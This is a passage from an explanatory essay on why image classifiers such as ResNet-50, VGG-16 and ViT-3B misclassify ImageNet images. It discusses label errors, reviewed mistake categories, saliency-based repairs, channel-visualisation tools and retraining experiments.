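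When the label is wrong, the prediction can be wrong too. Where the new labels ruled out the original one, the answers of the ten models that Volkov and colleagues tested fitted the new labels only 29% to 46% of the time. Some of the other answers must have repeated the original label. Guo's figures imply that ResNet-50 did this for more than a third of the mislabelled images (a quarter of all images times 28% is 7%, which leaves about 4% out of the 11.1% with wrong labels). These mistakes count as correct answers, so nobody traces them.

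Images with several valid labels account for another large share of errors. Peychev and colleagues automatically sorted the errors of 962 models and found that up to 60% of the answers that differed from the original label named something else in the picture. The share is higher for more accurate models, so it is probably lower for an old network like VGG-16.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) gives the most careful count of how many apparent mistakes are real. ViT-3B, a large vision transformer, made 676 apparent mistakes on 20,000 validation images, even though earlier researchers had listed several valid labels for these images. A panel of five reviewed all 676 and judged that in 298 cases the model's answer was correct or unclear, or the original label was wrong. The panel called 40.7% of the remaining 378 mistakes major, meaning that they would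 be obvious to a person who understood the classes.

The model's accuracy against the original labels was 89.5%, which implies about 2,100 errors in 20,000 images. Only about 18% of these were real mistakes by the panel's standard, and about 7% were major. Weaker networks surely make more of both. A dog labelled "cat" would presumably count as major, so the best-known example supporting the causal view may be a fairly uncommon kind of error.

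Peychev and colleagues ran their automatic sorting on the same 378 mistakes:

| Kind of mistake | Panel | Automatic sorting | Same image in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion of two similar classes | 242 | 224 | 192 |
| Object from a class that ImageNet lacks | 54 | 49 | 20 |
| Untypical example of its class | 30 | 12 | 12 |
| Spurious correlation | 52 | 31 | 7 |
| Unexplained | 0 | 62 | 0 |

Nearly two thirds of the mistakes were between similar classes, such as two breeds of dog. In the next group, the list of classes can itself be at fault. One picture labelled "syringe" contained a chinchilla, which isn't an ImageNet class, and the model predicted "hamster". A trace would probably lead to channels that respond to small furry animals, and it would be hard to say how those channels should have responded instead.

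The two methods agree least about spurious correlations, where a model relies on something that tends to accompany a class. The automatic method detects these only when the predicted class often appears in pictures with a class that is present in the image, so it misses links to scenery that has no class of its own. It also assigns the mildest explanation when several fit. The panel's count is probably better, but the two methods agree on only 7 images in this category, which is weak evidence for claims about how often networks rely on background.

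### How far one case speaks for others

An engineer can learn little about other errors by explaining one unless they share a cause. Levin and colleagues looked for shared causes by comparing saliency profiles. They found that a misclassified image's nearest neighbours were mostly errors between the same two classes, in either direction.

They also searched 10,000 correctly classified images and 10,000 misclassified ones. For a correctly classified image, 89.0% of the ten nearest neighbours were also correct, compared with 10.8% for a misclassified one. This split is weaker evidence of shared causes than it seems, because errors have larger gradients. Suppose two filters have standardised saliencies of 2 and 1 for an error, and −1.5 and −1.6 for a confident correct answer. The cosine similarity of the two profiles is −0.94, so the two images could hardly be neighbours, whatever they show.

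Comparing the saliency profiles with ordinary features is more informative. When the researchers searched for neighbours using late-layer activations, they found images with a similar layout, most of which the network had classified correctly. So images can have similar activations without sharing an error. But the saliency profiles had the advantage of using the true labels, which the activations didn't.

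The researchers then tested whether repairing one error also fixes similar ones. For each of more than 10,000 validation images that ResNet-50 had misclassified, they adjusted the salient filters, at most 1% of the total, by a single training step. They then checked the ten most similar errors in ImageNet-V2, a test set that other researchers had collected separately. The adjustment did not use these ten images. For comparison, they also adjusted random filters and the least salient ones, scaling those changes up to match the size of the change to the salient filters.

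Adjusting the salient filters corrected significantly more of the neighbours than either alternative did, and it raised confidence in their true classes more. This is good evidence that similar errors depend on some of the same filters. Levin and colleagues go further and conclude that the neighbours were wrong for similar reasons.

A simpler explanation is that the step just made the network favour one class over the other. If the image is a great Pyrenees that the network called a kuvasz, the step makes "great Pyrenees" more likely. This would help correct other great Pyrenees with the same error, even if the network had become no better at telling the breeds apart. It would also make kuvaszes harder to classify correctly, including those among the neighbours that the network had already called great Pyrenees. The researchers acknowledge that their adjustments introduced new errors. Counting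 the corrected neighbours separately for each direction of the confusion would help decide between the two explanations.

A repair that works for one pair of classes may not fix many other errors. In the 378 mistakes that Vasudevan and colleagues reviewed, most pairs of confused classes appeared only once or twice, and the most common pairs appeared five times. A channel can matter to many pairs, so repairing a channel for pointed ears might help with several breeds, but that needs to be tested on those breeds.

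*ChannelExplorer* (Rahat-uz-Zaman, Wang and Rosen) starts from the dataset instead of a single error. It presents an interactive tool that shows how well each layer of a network separates the classes. One view places images on a scatterplot according to their activations, so classes that the layer confuses overlap. In an example with five classes, the sharks overlapped, while the dogs split into several clusters.

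A second view compares images by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of channels that both images activate divided by the number that at least one of them activates. If one image activates 40 channels, another activates 50, and 30 of those channels are shared, the similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. A heat map then shows how active each channel is for each image, so a user can look for channels that respond to only one class, such as a channel that responds to dogs' eyes.

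For the misclassified dog, such a tool could show whether dogs in general overlap with cats in conv4_3 or this photograph is an exception. It could not show that the overlap caused the error, because two classes can share most of their active channels and still differ clearly in the few that the next layer depends on. Rahat-uz-Zaman and colleagues also use the tool to find mislabelled images, and say that poor separation often indicates faulty labels. An image labelled as a dog that appears among the cats could be a mislabelled cat or a dog that the network has confused with a cat, and someone has to look at the photograph to find out which.

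### What the network learned from

Researchers compute a trace from only the trained weights and a photograph, so it can't show which training images made a channel respond as it does. Two different training sets that produced the same weights would give identical contributions and ablation results for that photograph.

Channel 330 may respond to a dog's ear for any of several reasons. The training set may have had few dogs with pointed ears, so training rarely penalised the network for treating pointed ears as evidence for "cat". Some pictures of dogs may have carried the label "cat". Or a single channel for all pointed ears may have been useful because later layers could tell the animals apart.

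Looking at similar training images can suggest which explanation is right. Vasudevan and colleagues retrieved the ten nearest training images for each of ViT-3B's real mistakes. For a picture wrongly called "dishwasher", eight of the ten showed cluttered dishes with no dishwasher in view. The model also called a hammer "shovel". The hammer stood upright outdoors, like the shovels in all ten of its nearest training images. No other hammer in the validation set was upright or outdoors.

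These examples make the errors much easier to understand, and the researchers say such patterns were relatively common among the major spurious correlations they examined. But they measured similarity with a version of the model that had not yet been trained on ImageNet. The nearest images are therefore the ones that version represented as most similar, and not necessarily the ones that caused the mistake.

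Retraining the network without the suspect images directly tests whether the training data is at fault. Vasudevan and colleagues ran this test on 797 validation images that also appeared in the training set as exact copies, each with a different label. Training had therefore taught the network answers that would count as errors. When they removed the copies and retrained a ResNet-50 from scratch, its accuracy on those 797 images rose from 26.9% to 40.2%, a net gain of about 106 images, while its overall accuracy stayed at 76.0%. For ViT-3B, which had first trained on a much larger collection of images, accuracy on the same images rose only from 42.5% to 45.1%.

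The ResNet-50 result shows that training labels caused some of these errors, which tracing the first network could not have established. The copies were only part of the problem, since accuracy on these images remained far below the overall figure. Many of the images show similar breeds or several objects. Where the researchers could check, 66.2% of the labels on the training copies were also valid answers, which means much of what the network had learned from them wasn't wrong.

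For the dog that VGG-16 classified as a cat, a researcher could add more dogs with pointed ears to the training set, retrain the network, and see whether it now classifies the image as a dog. Retraining on the original images several times would show how much the classification varies by chance. The researcher couldn't find the same feature by looking up channel 330 in the new network, because training from different random weights may put it in another channel or spread it over several. If the new network classified the image as a dog but still had a channel that responded just as strongly to this ear, the extra dogs would have changed how the network used the response, so the response itself would not have been the fault.
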